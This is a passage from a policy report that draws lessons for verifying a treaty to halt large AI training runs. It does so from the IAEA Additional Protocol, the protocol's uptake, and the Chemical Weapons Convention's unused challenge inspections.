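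The 24 hours' notice is a small part of the delay. Seven months could pass between the shipment and the visit if everyone used the full time allowed. Uranium dust would probably still be at the site, but a small cluster of AI chips could have finished a banned training run well before then.

### Neither "anywhere, anytime" nor a challenge inspection

Under the protocol, the agency can ask to visit any place in the country, but it has to give notice and visit during working hours. Away from nuclear sites, it usually needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and at an undeclared place its inspectors have to start by taking samples. People sometimes describe the protocol as "anywhere, anytime" inspection, which overstates the access it gives.

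Complementary access also differs from a challenge inspection because no state has to accuse another. The agency's staff can follow up their own questions without a vote of the Board. South Korea tried to limit the grounds for sampling at such places to a state's own reports and earlier visits. The secretariat objected that this would exclude public sources, and nobody supported the proposal. The agency can therefore use anything it learns, including a tip from another government, which can pass on its suspicions without a public quarrel.

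This trigger is stronger than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, where either the United States or China could veto a visit to a suspected site. The Additional Protocol is weaker when a state refuses access. It has no penalties of its own and relies on the Board's older powers, which did not get inspectors into North Korea's two waste sites.

### What a data center protocol could copy

The building-by-building declaration would transfer to AI computing almost unchanged. An operator would submit a map of its campus and describe each building on it. The site would include the substations and cooling plants that serve it. Inspectors could then ask about any building on the map without first having to suspect wrongdoing.

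The trade reports would also suit AI chips, which few companies make and many countries import. If an exporter reported 5,000 chips and the importer's register showed 4,000, the agency could ask about the difference. The United States argued in the nuclear talks that lists should use technical measurements, because nobody can verify what an exporter believes a product is for. This is good advice for chips too, because their speed is easier to establish than their purpose. The protocol's way of updating its lists is also useful. The Board can amend them on expert advice, and the changes take effect four months later, so states don't have to ratify the treaty again each time the technology changes.

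The two-hour rule would be more powerful in a data center than in a nuclear plant. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors at declared data centers, so the rule could cover every room at all times. But the operator would learn from the written reasons which logs to delete before the inspection, so inspectors would need another way to secure the records.

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is worth copying closely, along with the sentence Greece wanted. An operator could still protect its secrets, but the agency would decide what inspectors had to check.

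Other clauses would do harm if a new treaty copied them. The rules on research are strict for governments and lenient for private firms, but private companies do most of the leading AI research. The "every reasonable effort" clause has the same problem, because most large data centers are private too. That clause made sense for factories that no nuclear regulator had visited. A treaty to halt AI would need governments to license data centers first, so that they could promise access without exceptions. It would also have to drop the ban on systematic checking. The committee rejected random sampling as a way to choose places to visit, but random checks make it practical to find a few false entries among millions of workload records.

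Environmental sampling has no real equivalent in AI computing. A finished computation leaves no residue on the racks that would show whether the chips had trained a model or answered customers' questions. The nearest substitute is a record that leaves the operator's control while the chips are working, such as the hashes in Cankaya's design. This requires equipment installed in advance, so it could not help at a secret site.

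The protocol's procedure for undeclared places would fail for data centers. At an undeclared place, nuclear inspectors must take samples first and may look around only if the results leave the question open. They also need the state's consent for any method beyond looking and measuring radiation, so they would presumably need it to open a server or copy its logs. Inspectors at a suspected data center would have to start by looking around, and they would need the right to examine the machines.

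## Which states accepted the Additional Protocol, and which did not

By June 2026, 29 years after the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol, 140 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). That is about three-quarters of all such states, a high share for a voluntary measure. But the remaining quarter includes Iran, Syria and Saudi Arabia, where other governments would especially like inspectors to have wider access.

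### A fast start, then one or two a year

Australia was first, in December 1997. Other governments often took years to get from signature to entry into force, as the dates in IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* show:

| State | Signed | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | September 1997 | December 1997 | Under 3 months |
| Japan | December 1998 | December 1999 | 1 year |
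| China | December 1998 | March 2002 | 3 years 3 months |
| South Korea | June 1999 | February 2004 | 4 years 8 months |
| Germany | September 1998 | April 2004 | 5 years 7 months |
| Russia | March 2000 | October 2007 | 7 years 7 months |
| United States | June 1998 | January 2009 | 10 years 7 months |
| India | May 2009 | July 2014 | 5 years 2 months |
| Algeria | February 2018 | Not in force | |

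About 120 states had a protocol by the end of 2012, including the five recognized nuclear powers. Only about two dozen more followed in the next twelve years, many of them countries with little or no nuclear industry, such as Vanuatu. At the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 non-nuclear-armed states had both agreements, 47 had only the basic one and four had neither. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought its protocol into force in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records. (The IAEA's own totals are six higher because they include India and the five nuclear powers.)

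Guinea and Somalia went from having neither agreement to having both, so the number of states with only the basic safeguards agreement stayed at 46. Many of these states, such as Tuvalu and San Marino, have little for inspectors to inspect. The 2026 edition of the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a yearly report from the aid organization Norwegian People's Aid, counts 64 states that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons. Ten of them have no protocol in force. Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia have signed one, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela have not.

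### The holdouts' reasons

Brazil declared in its 2008 national defense strategy that it would accept no additions to its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Under that treaty, most members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Brazil thinks it has kept its half of the bargain, and warhead figures support its complaint about disarmament. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates that nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use in early 2026, up from 9,272 in 2017. Brazil also has secrets to protect, since it enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

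Argentina and Brazil have checked each other's nuclear material since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. Both governments argue that this already gives unusual assurance, and Argentina has seemed unwilling to accept the protocol without Brazil. Mutual inspections are an achievement for former rivals, but checking known plants does little to address concerns that others may exist.

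Egypt sees no reason to accept more inspection while its neighbor Israel accepts so much less. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and admits IAEA inspectors only to specified facilities.

Saudi Arabia's position looks more like bargaining. Until 2024 it had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures in countries with very little nuclear material. It gave that up as its nuclear program grew. It then negotiated a nuclear cooperation deal with the United States that leaves out the Additional Protocol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026. The US Congress had yet to approve the deal. The accompanying inspection text uses the protocol's notice periods of two and 24 hours, but only at "covered" sites. Saudi Arabia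 would promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else.

In 1980s Iraq, such a text would have let inspectors into the secret laboratories next to the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, but not into the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which Iraq never declared. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the Saudi terms "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access. Reuters pointed out that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs at least the acquiescence of the United States. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. A government that wants to keep that option has a reason to avoid inspections of undeclared places.

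A state that signs an Additional Protocol can point to its good intentions for decades without giving inspectors any extra access. Belarus and Malaysia signed in 2005 and have not yet brought their protocols into force. The IAEA's Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2025.

### Can a voluntary measure be the standard?

The European Union and Japan call the basic agreement and the Additional Protocol together the "current verification standard". Japan's delegate stressed this in June 2026 after listening to that morning's debate, so other speakers had probably disputed it. Holdouts object that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only the basic agreement. If enough governments call the voluntary protocol part of the standard, a country that declines it looks as if it is breaking the rules even though it is not.

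They also object to being asked by nuclear powers that do not accept full IAEA safeguards themselves. In 2023, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again demanded that those powers do so, Hiroshima for Peace reports. The IAEA's yearly finding on the five nuclear powers covers only "selected facilities", and concludes that the material there either stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards by the state. The five states' agreements allow such withdrawals, but Brazil has no comparable right to withdraw uranium for weapons.

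The holdouts are right about the law, and their complaint about fairness is serious. But neither the law nor the size of the American arsenal helps inspectors determine whether Egypt has a hidden plant. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency cannot, without the protocol's measures, give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

Supporters of disarmament didn't make the protocol compulsory either. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires the protocol only of non-nuclear members that already had one in January 2021, when the treaty took effect. Malaysia and Venezuela have joined the treaty but still have no protocol in force.

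### What persuaded the others

Suppliers of nuclear technology had the most to offer states in return for accepting the protocol. The United States made it a condition of its 2009 nuclear deal with the United Arab Emirates, which signed the protocol that April and brought it into force in December 2010. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but accepted a regional arrangement like ABACC in the meantime, which suited Argentina and Brazil. The Saudi deal would be bigger than the Emirati one, and it suggests that a supplier may relax its condition when it badly wants the sale.

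Some countries accepted the protocol as members of a regional group. It took effect in Germany, France, Italy and the other members of the European Union on 30 April 2004, and countries that joined the Union after that have since come under the European agreement. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Central Asia is the only regional treaty that requires its members to adopt the protocol. All five members have adopted it, but three had it in force before they signed the regional treaty in 2006, so the requirement could have made a difference only for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

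Diplomatic pressure had mixed results. Libya signed the Additional Protocol in March 2004, less than three months after renouncing its secret weapons program, and brought it into force in 2006. Iran signed in December 2003, after its undeclared nuclear work was exposed, but never ratified it. The IAEA normally uses much gentler persuasion. In the year to June 2025, its staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

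A binding deadline for the basic safeguards agreement may have done more to spread the Additional Protocol. The nuclear ban treaty gives new members 18 months to bring the safeguards agreement into force, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor credits this rule with helping to get six countries to do so. Five of the six also have the Additional Protocol. A government that is already putting one agreement through its parliament can add a second with little extra work.

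It is harder to credit the American example with persuading other states to accept the protocol. The United States helped get the model text approved in 1997 by offering to accept most of it, but its own protocol did not enter into force until 2009, years after those of Japan, Canada, Germany and South Korea. Brazil and Egypt still did not accept the protocol after that.

### How often inspectors use the access

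Complementary access, the protocol's short-notice visits, makes up a small share of the IAEA's verifications in the field. The IAEA made 140 such visits out of 2,843 verifications in 2017, and 183 out of 3,011 in 2018. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* gives 149 out of almost 3,000 for 2019. That is 5 or 6% of the total each year, or little more than one visit a year for each state with a protocol. In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 verifications of all kinds at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

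Brazil and others had worried about inspectors roaming through factories, and these numbers should ease that worry. They also mean that the protocol can't rely on searching a whole country, so inspectors have to know where to look.

### How the IAEA judges a whole state

For each country, an IAEA team compares the government's reports, inspection results, and outside information such as news, scientific papers and tips from other states. If something doesn't match, the IAEA asks the government about it and sometimes makes a visit.

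The team also identifies routes the country could take to obtain enough material for a bomb, such as diverting declared uranium or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimates how long each would take. The agency calls a route "near term" if it would take two years or less, "medium term" if it would take up to five, and "long term" beyond that. It makes more frequent and intensive checks on short routes and those with the most dangerous material. For steps a state might take at undeclared places, the team relies mainly on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters. By mid-2025, the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

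If the team finds no sign of diverted material, misused facilities or undeclared work anywhere in the country, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion only for states with both the basic agreement and the Additional Protocol. For states with just the basic agreement, its conclusion covers only declared material. According to the European Union, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63.

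The evaluation can take a long time. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, but 2024 was the first year for which the agency drew the broader conclusion about the country. A state that receives this conclusion can expect fewer routine inspections at its declared plants, which gives nuclear operators a reason to want the protocol too. The agency has to renew the conclusion every year, and war can prevent this. It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from checking some of the country's material.

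### The same method applied to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper from the IASEAI conference, takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses in these evaluations and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She asks how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needs several governments, who would want it and how soon it could work. Three of her examples get very different ratings:

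| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary extra reports by states | Developers publish summaries of computing use, safety tests and incidents | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data center | Low |

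The database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and the hardware list rates lowest because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. This order is inconvenient for a halt treaty because Scher and colleagues' draft depends on such a list, the chip register, and there would be little to check against a database of public information until states had declared something.

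Krawec thinks the IAEA's main strength is comparing sources that a state would find hard to falsify all at once. Suppose a government declares 20,000 chips on a campus and inspectors count 20,000. If the electricity company's filings show enough power for 60,000, and the operator is hiring staff for three halls but has declared only one, an AI monitoring agency has good reason to ask about the other two halls.

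The IAEA's timetable would transfer less well, because its evaluations run on a roughly yearly cycle. Every chip cluster the draft would monitor could reach its upper FLOP limit within two years, so all would fall into the IAEA's "near term" category. An AI agency would have to sort its routes by whether they take hours, weeks or months, and rely on continuous records at the large declared sites. State evaluation seems much better suited to finding secret data centers, since buying the chips and constructing the building usually take long enough for analysts to notice.

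### A treaty that needs the leading powers first

The protocol's record is encouraging about the many countries that might join an AI treaty later. Most governments will accept short-notice visits to undeclared places if they want foreign technology, if their neighbors are joining, or if they have little to hide. Countries that import AI chips would face similar pressures.

The record is much less encouraging for the United States and China. The United States took more than ten years to bring its protocol into force and China a little over three, even though each had chosen its own terms. If inspectors had to wait as long as China took before gaining any rights, the largest AI data center would be almost fifty times as big by then if it kept growing at its recent rate. Neither country depends on a supplier that could make inspection access a condition of supply, as Washington did with the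 Emirates, although China wants American chips.

A halt treaty might face a weaker version of Brazil's objection, because its ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China. But Scher and colleagues' draft gives those two countries a veto over inspections, so Brazil or India could reasonably object to opening their data centers on terms that the United States and China can escape.

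Making the Additional Protocol voluntary was tolerable because the basic agreements already covered most known nuclear plants outside the weapon states. No comparable agreements cover AI computing. If the drafters put access to undeclared sites in an optional protocol, countries with few chips would probably sign first. That access would therefore have to be in the main treaty, which should not take effect until both leading powers have accepted it in full.

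## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for access to undeclared sites, and the main text of a halt treaty would need to do the same. The convention took effect in April 1997 and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. By joining, each of its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that any other member could have international inspectors sent anywhere on its territory. This is probably the broadest right of inspection the big powers have granted one another, and there is no sign that any member had used it by late 2026.

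### From the request to the report

Article IX of the convention creates the right to request a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the deadlines. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

A government that suspects another sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request names the country, the place where inspectors will enter it, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The deadlines then run as follows:

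| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council may stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote of all its members |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | The accused state learns which site they want to see |
| Hour 0 | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| By hour 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
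| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| Up to 72 hours after they get there | The two sides may go on bargaining over the perimeter |
| By hour 108 | The state lets the inspectors in |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return to base | Preliminary report |
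| Within 20 days of the inspection | Draft final report, which the inspected state may comment on |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | Final report, which goes to all members |

The state's counterproposal for the perimeter must contain the whole area that the accuser asked for. A wider perimeter helps the state because inspectors have to wait outside it, farther from the buildings. If the two sides can't agree, the state's version applies, but the state must still let inspectors into the original area by hour 108, so it gains only time. At chemical plants and weapons sites that it has already declared, a state can gain much less time, because inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and go in after a briefing of at most three hours.

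At an undeclared site, the state can have about 120 hours between learning the location and giving inspectors access. Asada's *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* cites experts who think this is tolerable because instruments can find traces of chemical weapons production in reaction vessels even after a thorough wash. Inspectors must still reach the right vessel. Computing evidence is far less durable, and in 120 hours about 2,300 H100s could complete a training run at the draft halt treaty's upper limit.

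The convention tries to stop the state from removing evidence in the meantime. Until the inspectors reach the perimeter, the state itself may keep the record of departing vehicles, which Asada calls "utterly meaningless" if the state intends to cheat. After they arrive, the inspectors log and photograph the traffic and can search vehicles within limits, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. They can also take air, soil and water samples in a strip 50 meters wide around the site. The exemption for people and private cars hardly matters when the evidence is a steel reactor, but it would let someone carry out a trained AI model on a small drive.

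### What the inspected state may cover

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the state negotiate access to each place. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to testing for the presence of listed chemicals. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also do whatever is necessary to protect national security, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. Negotiators later kept the national security ground out of the model Additional Protocol.

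If a site has too many sensitive rooms to open them all, the state can ask inspectors to choose a certain number to enter. If they may pick 10 rooms out of 40, they have a 25% chance of finding a forbidden laboratory in a single room. If the work is spread over four rooms, they have a 70% chance of finding at least one. Random selection is therefore much less effective against a compact program than a large one, unless inspectors have another clue about where to look, such as a heavy power cable.

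If the state covers something or closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that nothing forbidden is there. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must also respect its own constitution's limits on searches, which can leave gaps in the inspection. In Japan, for example, an owner who refuses to admit inspectors faces a fine. Asada points out that an inspection could fail more easily under such a system than under one that relies on search warrants.

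British officials tested these rules on their own government's secret sites. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports their main lesson, that inspectors can be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that a host could be too helpful, because inspectors who felt they were being led around became suspicious.

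The rules for this kind of managed access would need rewriting for data centers. The convention expressly allows a state to cover its computers and log them off, which is sensible when inspectors are looking for chemical weapons, but inspectors at a data center would need to examine the computers themselves.

### How "anytime, anywhere" shrank

In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union rejected this "anytime, anywhere" approach as a license to spy. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that his country would accept mandatory challenge inspections.

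After the Soviet Union accepted the intrusive inspections that the United States had proposed, Western governments had to think seriously about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, most of which had nothing to do with chemicals. In 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker version, with more delay and more ways to protect secrets. Negotiators finished the convention the following year.

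Negotiators reduced the speed and depth of access, but the final text still covers every location, sets no annual quota and gives the accused state no right to refuse an inspection.

Britain had foreseen that states might not request inspections if doing so meant accusing another state. In 1989 it proposed adding a milder "ad hoc inspection", which a state could request without alleging a breach, to check whether a site contained something its owner should have declared. The proposal failed because developing countries found it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a similar power, called complementary access, in its Additional Protocol.

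The negotiators also left it unclear who would judge the results. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the full membership determine whether a violation had occurred, and the text requires only that the Council "address any concerns" about it. Trapp (2019) nevertheless infers from the voting rules, in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that the Council has the power to decide this. Nobody has had to settle the question, because no challenge inspection has produced a report.

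### Twenty-nine years without a request

Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the convention, recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in its early years. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that there had been none since 1997. No member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is the convention's other formal procedure for emergencies.

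The OPCW has had a good deal of practice with challenge inspections. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trials, usually with teams of about ten. That year, Tucker had 28 experts work through a larger fictional case, a 700-acre chemical complex that would need 30 inspectors. In this scenario, the only two airlines with daily flights had ten free seats each, so the whole team could not arrive on the same day.

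More recently, inspectors have rehearsed with real chemical agents in Slovakia and taken courses in interviewing and negotiation. Member states have been slower to prepare. By May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. About a quarter did not offer the two-year visas that the convention requires, so visa paperwork can delay an inspection well before any negotiation over the site's perimeter.

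### Why governments have not asked

In January 2002 the US official John Bolton called challenge inspections an "indispensable tool". The next year, at the first conference to review the convention, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapon, but it did not request a challenge inspection. Iran denied the allegation and accused the United States of violations in return.

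Asada suggests that the United States never requested a challenge inspection because it feared retaliation. An accused state would feel entitled to send inspectors to an American base, and a US law lets the president refuse them, which would put the United States in breach of the convention. This may explain why the United States made no request, but it can hardly explain why no other member did. Many of the 193 members have few military secrets and little to fear from a retaliatory inspection. Britain has many secrets, but its trial inspections suggested that it could protect them, and it still made no request.

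A second worry is that an inspection could wrongly clear a country. If inspectors went to Iran and found nothing, many people would assume Iran was innocent, and the United States would find it harder to justify acting alone. This worry is reasonable when a government knows roughly what its rival is doing but not where, because the request has to identify a site. It is weaker when intelligence points to a particular building, because chemical residues last.

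A request could also reveal how the accusing state got its information. The convention asks for "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, but a request with little evidence would probably go ahead, because stopping it takes a three-quarters vote of the Council. Even naming the site gives something away, and might endanger a spy inside the plant. Fear of exposing sources probably prevents some requests, though American satellite images did help the IAEA identify North Korea's two waste sites.

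A larger part of the explanation is that members have easier options than a challenge inspection. A member can ask another for an explanation and must get an answer within ten days. It can also ask the Council to obtain one, or invite OPCW experts to its own territory. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain as well as Syria. Even states at war seek such visits. Russia regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that Russia hopes to receive OPCW experts in 2027. Open Nuclear Network (2024), in a study of the nuclear test ban, draws on chemical and biological cases to argue that governments build confidence more easily behind the scenes, because formal procedures give them a public stage they can misuse.

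These routes work best when the state with the evidence wants a visit. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used. Britain also said publicly that Russia had an undeclared chemical program, and its diplomats had long argued that members should use challenge inspections regularly. This made Britain as likely as any country to request one. But it never formally pursued the undeclared program at the OPCW, according to Trapp. Inspectors could not have determined from the Salisbury samples which building in Russia to visit.

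Challenge inspections have gone unused for so many years that their disuse is now itself a reason not to request one. Developing countries tend to regard them as a last resort, and India has compared them to entering someone else's house, which should not become a habit. The longer states go without requesting one, the more serious an accusation the first request will seem, and the more damage a failed first inspection could do. Asada proposes that a state make later requests easier by first requesting an inspection of a friendly country over a technical question, but no state seems to have tried this.

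### What states did in Syria instead

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and Western threats of military strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The Council then gave inspectors an even stronger power than ordinary challenge inspections provide. They were to visit any site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter, and the Council could not stop the visit. Trapp reports that nobody used this power either.

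Inspectors supervised the removal of the weapons Syria had declared, but by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about the declaration. The Director-General set up two special missions, one to investigate attacks and the other to look for gaps in the declaration. Both depended on the Syrian government's consent. Trapp thinks member states considered the formal procedures too politically risky and worried that a botched first attempt to use the procedures would damage them.

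Inspectors on the special missions entered Syria during its war and gathered evidence that a challenge inspection might never have reached. But because member states hadn't agreed on the missions' rules in advance, Syria and Russia could dispute the inspectors' methods whenever they disliked the findings. After a joint UN-OPCW team blamed the Syrian military for some of the chemical attacks, Russia vetoed the extension of the team's mandate. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organization's own staff identify those responsible.

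In April 2018, American, British and French forces struck Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. There would have been just about enough time, since inspectors can in principle be inside a site five days after notice, and Russia could not have blocked the inspection with its vote alone. However, Syria might have refused to let inspectors in during the war.

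The missing weapons became accessible only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's head visited Damascus and spoke of "eleven years of obstruction" (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2025). In August 2025, experts from the old regime told the new authorities about a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors visited it in 2026, after Syria had provided what they needed to travel there safely (OPCW, 2026). Syria regained its OPCW voting rights that July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

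The OPCW's new head praised Syria's cooperation in November, according to the Syrian state news agency article *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Money may now be a bigger obstacle than access. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

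### Can an unused right deter?

Defenders of challenge inspections say their main purpose is deterrence, so a lack of requests proves little. A government that wants a secret nerve gas plant knows that inspectors could arrive at any time and that a vote to stop them is unlikely. It has to design the plant so that it can hide the evidence within five days, which costs money and slows production. Some governments may have decided that a secret plant wasn't worth building, and other countries would not know about those decisions.

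The threat of a challenge inspection can deter violations, but only if governments believe it. Britain has argued that challenge inspections would deter more if states saw them happen fairly often. Since 1997, the United States has accused Iran of violations and Britain has accused Russia, but neither accuser requested a challenge inspection. Syria had special reason to expect one after 2013 and still hid part of its program. The right to request an inspection probably still deters cautious governments with few allies, but it seems to do little to deter reckless governments or those with a powerful protector.

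The convention's routine inspections have met much less difficulty. By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections of all kinds. Early on, inspectors spent most of their effort watching states destroy their declared weapons, but they also visit the chemical industry. The program for 2003 included 132 industrial sites, 60 of them ordinary chemical plants outside the categories of greatest concern. Mathews writes that these visits mostly went smoothly and that the inspected states cooperated fully. In 2002 the office that protects companies' secrets received only three reports of minor lapses, and no confidential information leaked.

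Chemical companies accept routine inspections because they imply no accusation and because competitors are inspected too. Routine inspections of data centers could become just as ordinary, but like the chemical inspections, they would cover only declared sites.

### Votes to block and votes to approve

The Council normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and in practice prefers consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. A challenge inspection, however, goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. A member that abstains or is absent in effect supports the inspection.

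The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has the opposite rule. An on-site inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council, so a member's absence would help the accused state. Twenty-two members could block an inspection by opposing it or not voting, while a chemical inspection can go ahead if as few as 11 members support it or don't vote.

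In Scher and colleagues' draft for AI, either the United States or China can block a challenge inspection alone. Their Council could not simply adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which bars both the accuser and the accused from voting, because it has only two members. If one accused the other, nobody could stop even an absurd request. A blocking vote under that rule needs a larger council, like the one in the earlier web draft.

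Even so, the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a voting rule that favors inspection is not enough to produce one. The rule matters only after one government has decided to accuse another by requesting a challenge inspection, and no government has done so.

### An alarm instead of an accuser

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes taking the decision to call an inspection away from governments. The article, on Uppsala University's website, came out of an online research event in April 2026. Under the proposal, a new international organization would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any measurements operators volunteered. An anomaly in the amount or location of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. The article argues that governments tend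 not to invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so verification must not depend on someone's willingness to accuse.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analyses a database of 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. It finds that international bodies run 9 of the 13 challenge arrangements, but only 21% of all arrangements. This weakly supports giving challenge inspections to an international inspectorate, because 13 is a small sample and the database records only what treaties provide for. A right that nobody has used therefore counts as much as one that inspectors use every month.

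The diagnosis fits the chemical record well. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded the Council (OPCW, 2025), but IAEA staff can follow up their own questions under the Additional Protocol. An automatic alarm would go further, because staff would not have to choose whom to suspect.

However, someone would have to decide how sensitive the alarm should be, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this open. Suppose the organization checks 1,000 data centers every day. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, inspectors will have to fly out about once a day. If one in 100,000 does, there will be about four false alarms a year, but the system would probably miss a lot of violations. At a large site, ordinary swings in demand would hide a forbidden run spread over three months. Governments would bargain over the alarm threshold as they once bargained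 over the number of inspections, and once they knew the threshold, they could keep their cheating just below it.

The data are another weakness, because no one reports measurements from an undeclared data center, and the figures on its electricity use may come from a utility that its government controls. The alarm would work best at declared sites, where a halt treaty could station inspectors, and worst at hidden ones, which are the reason for having challenge inspections. Staffing would also be difficult, because the agency would need people who can tell an odd but innocent computation from a banned one. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn an estimated $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

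An alarm that automatically triggers an inspection would not guarantee access. A government with a powerful ally could still refuse the inspectors and count on that ally to prevent any penalty. But the refusal would be on record, and no country would have had to make an accusation or reveal a source. To reduce disruption from false alarms, a treaty could combine the automatic trigger with the chemical convention's blocking vote, so that an inspection went ahead unless a large majority called it off within 12 hours. The treaty should not copy the convention's further delay of up to 108 hours before inspectors can enter the site.

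## How the United States limited inspections of its own sites

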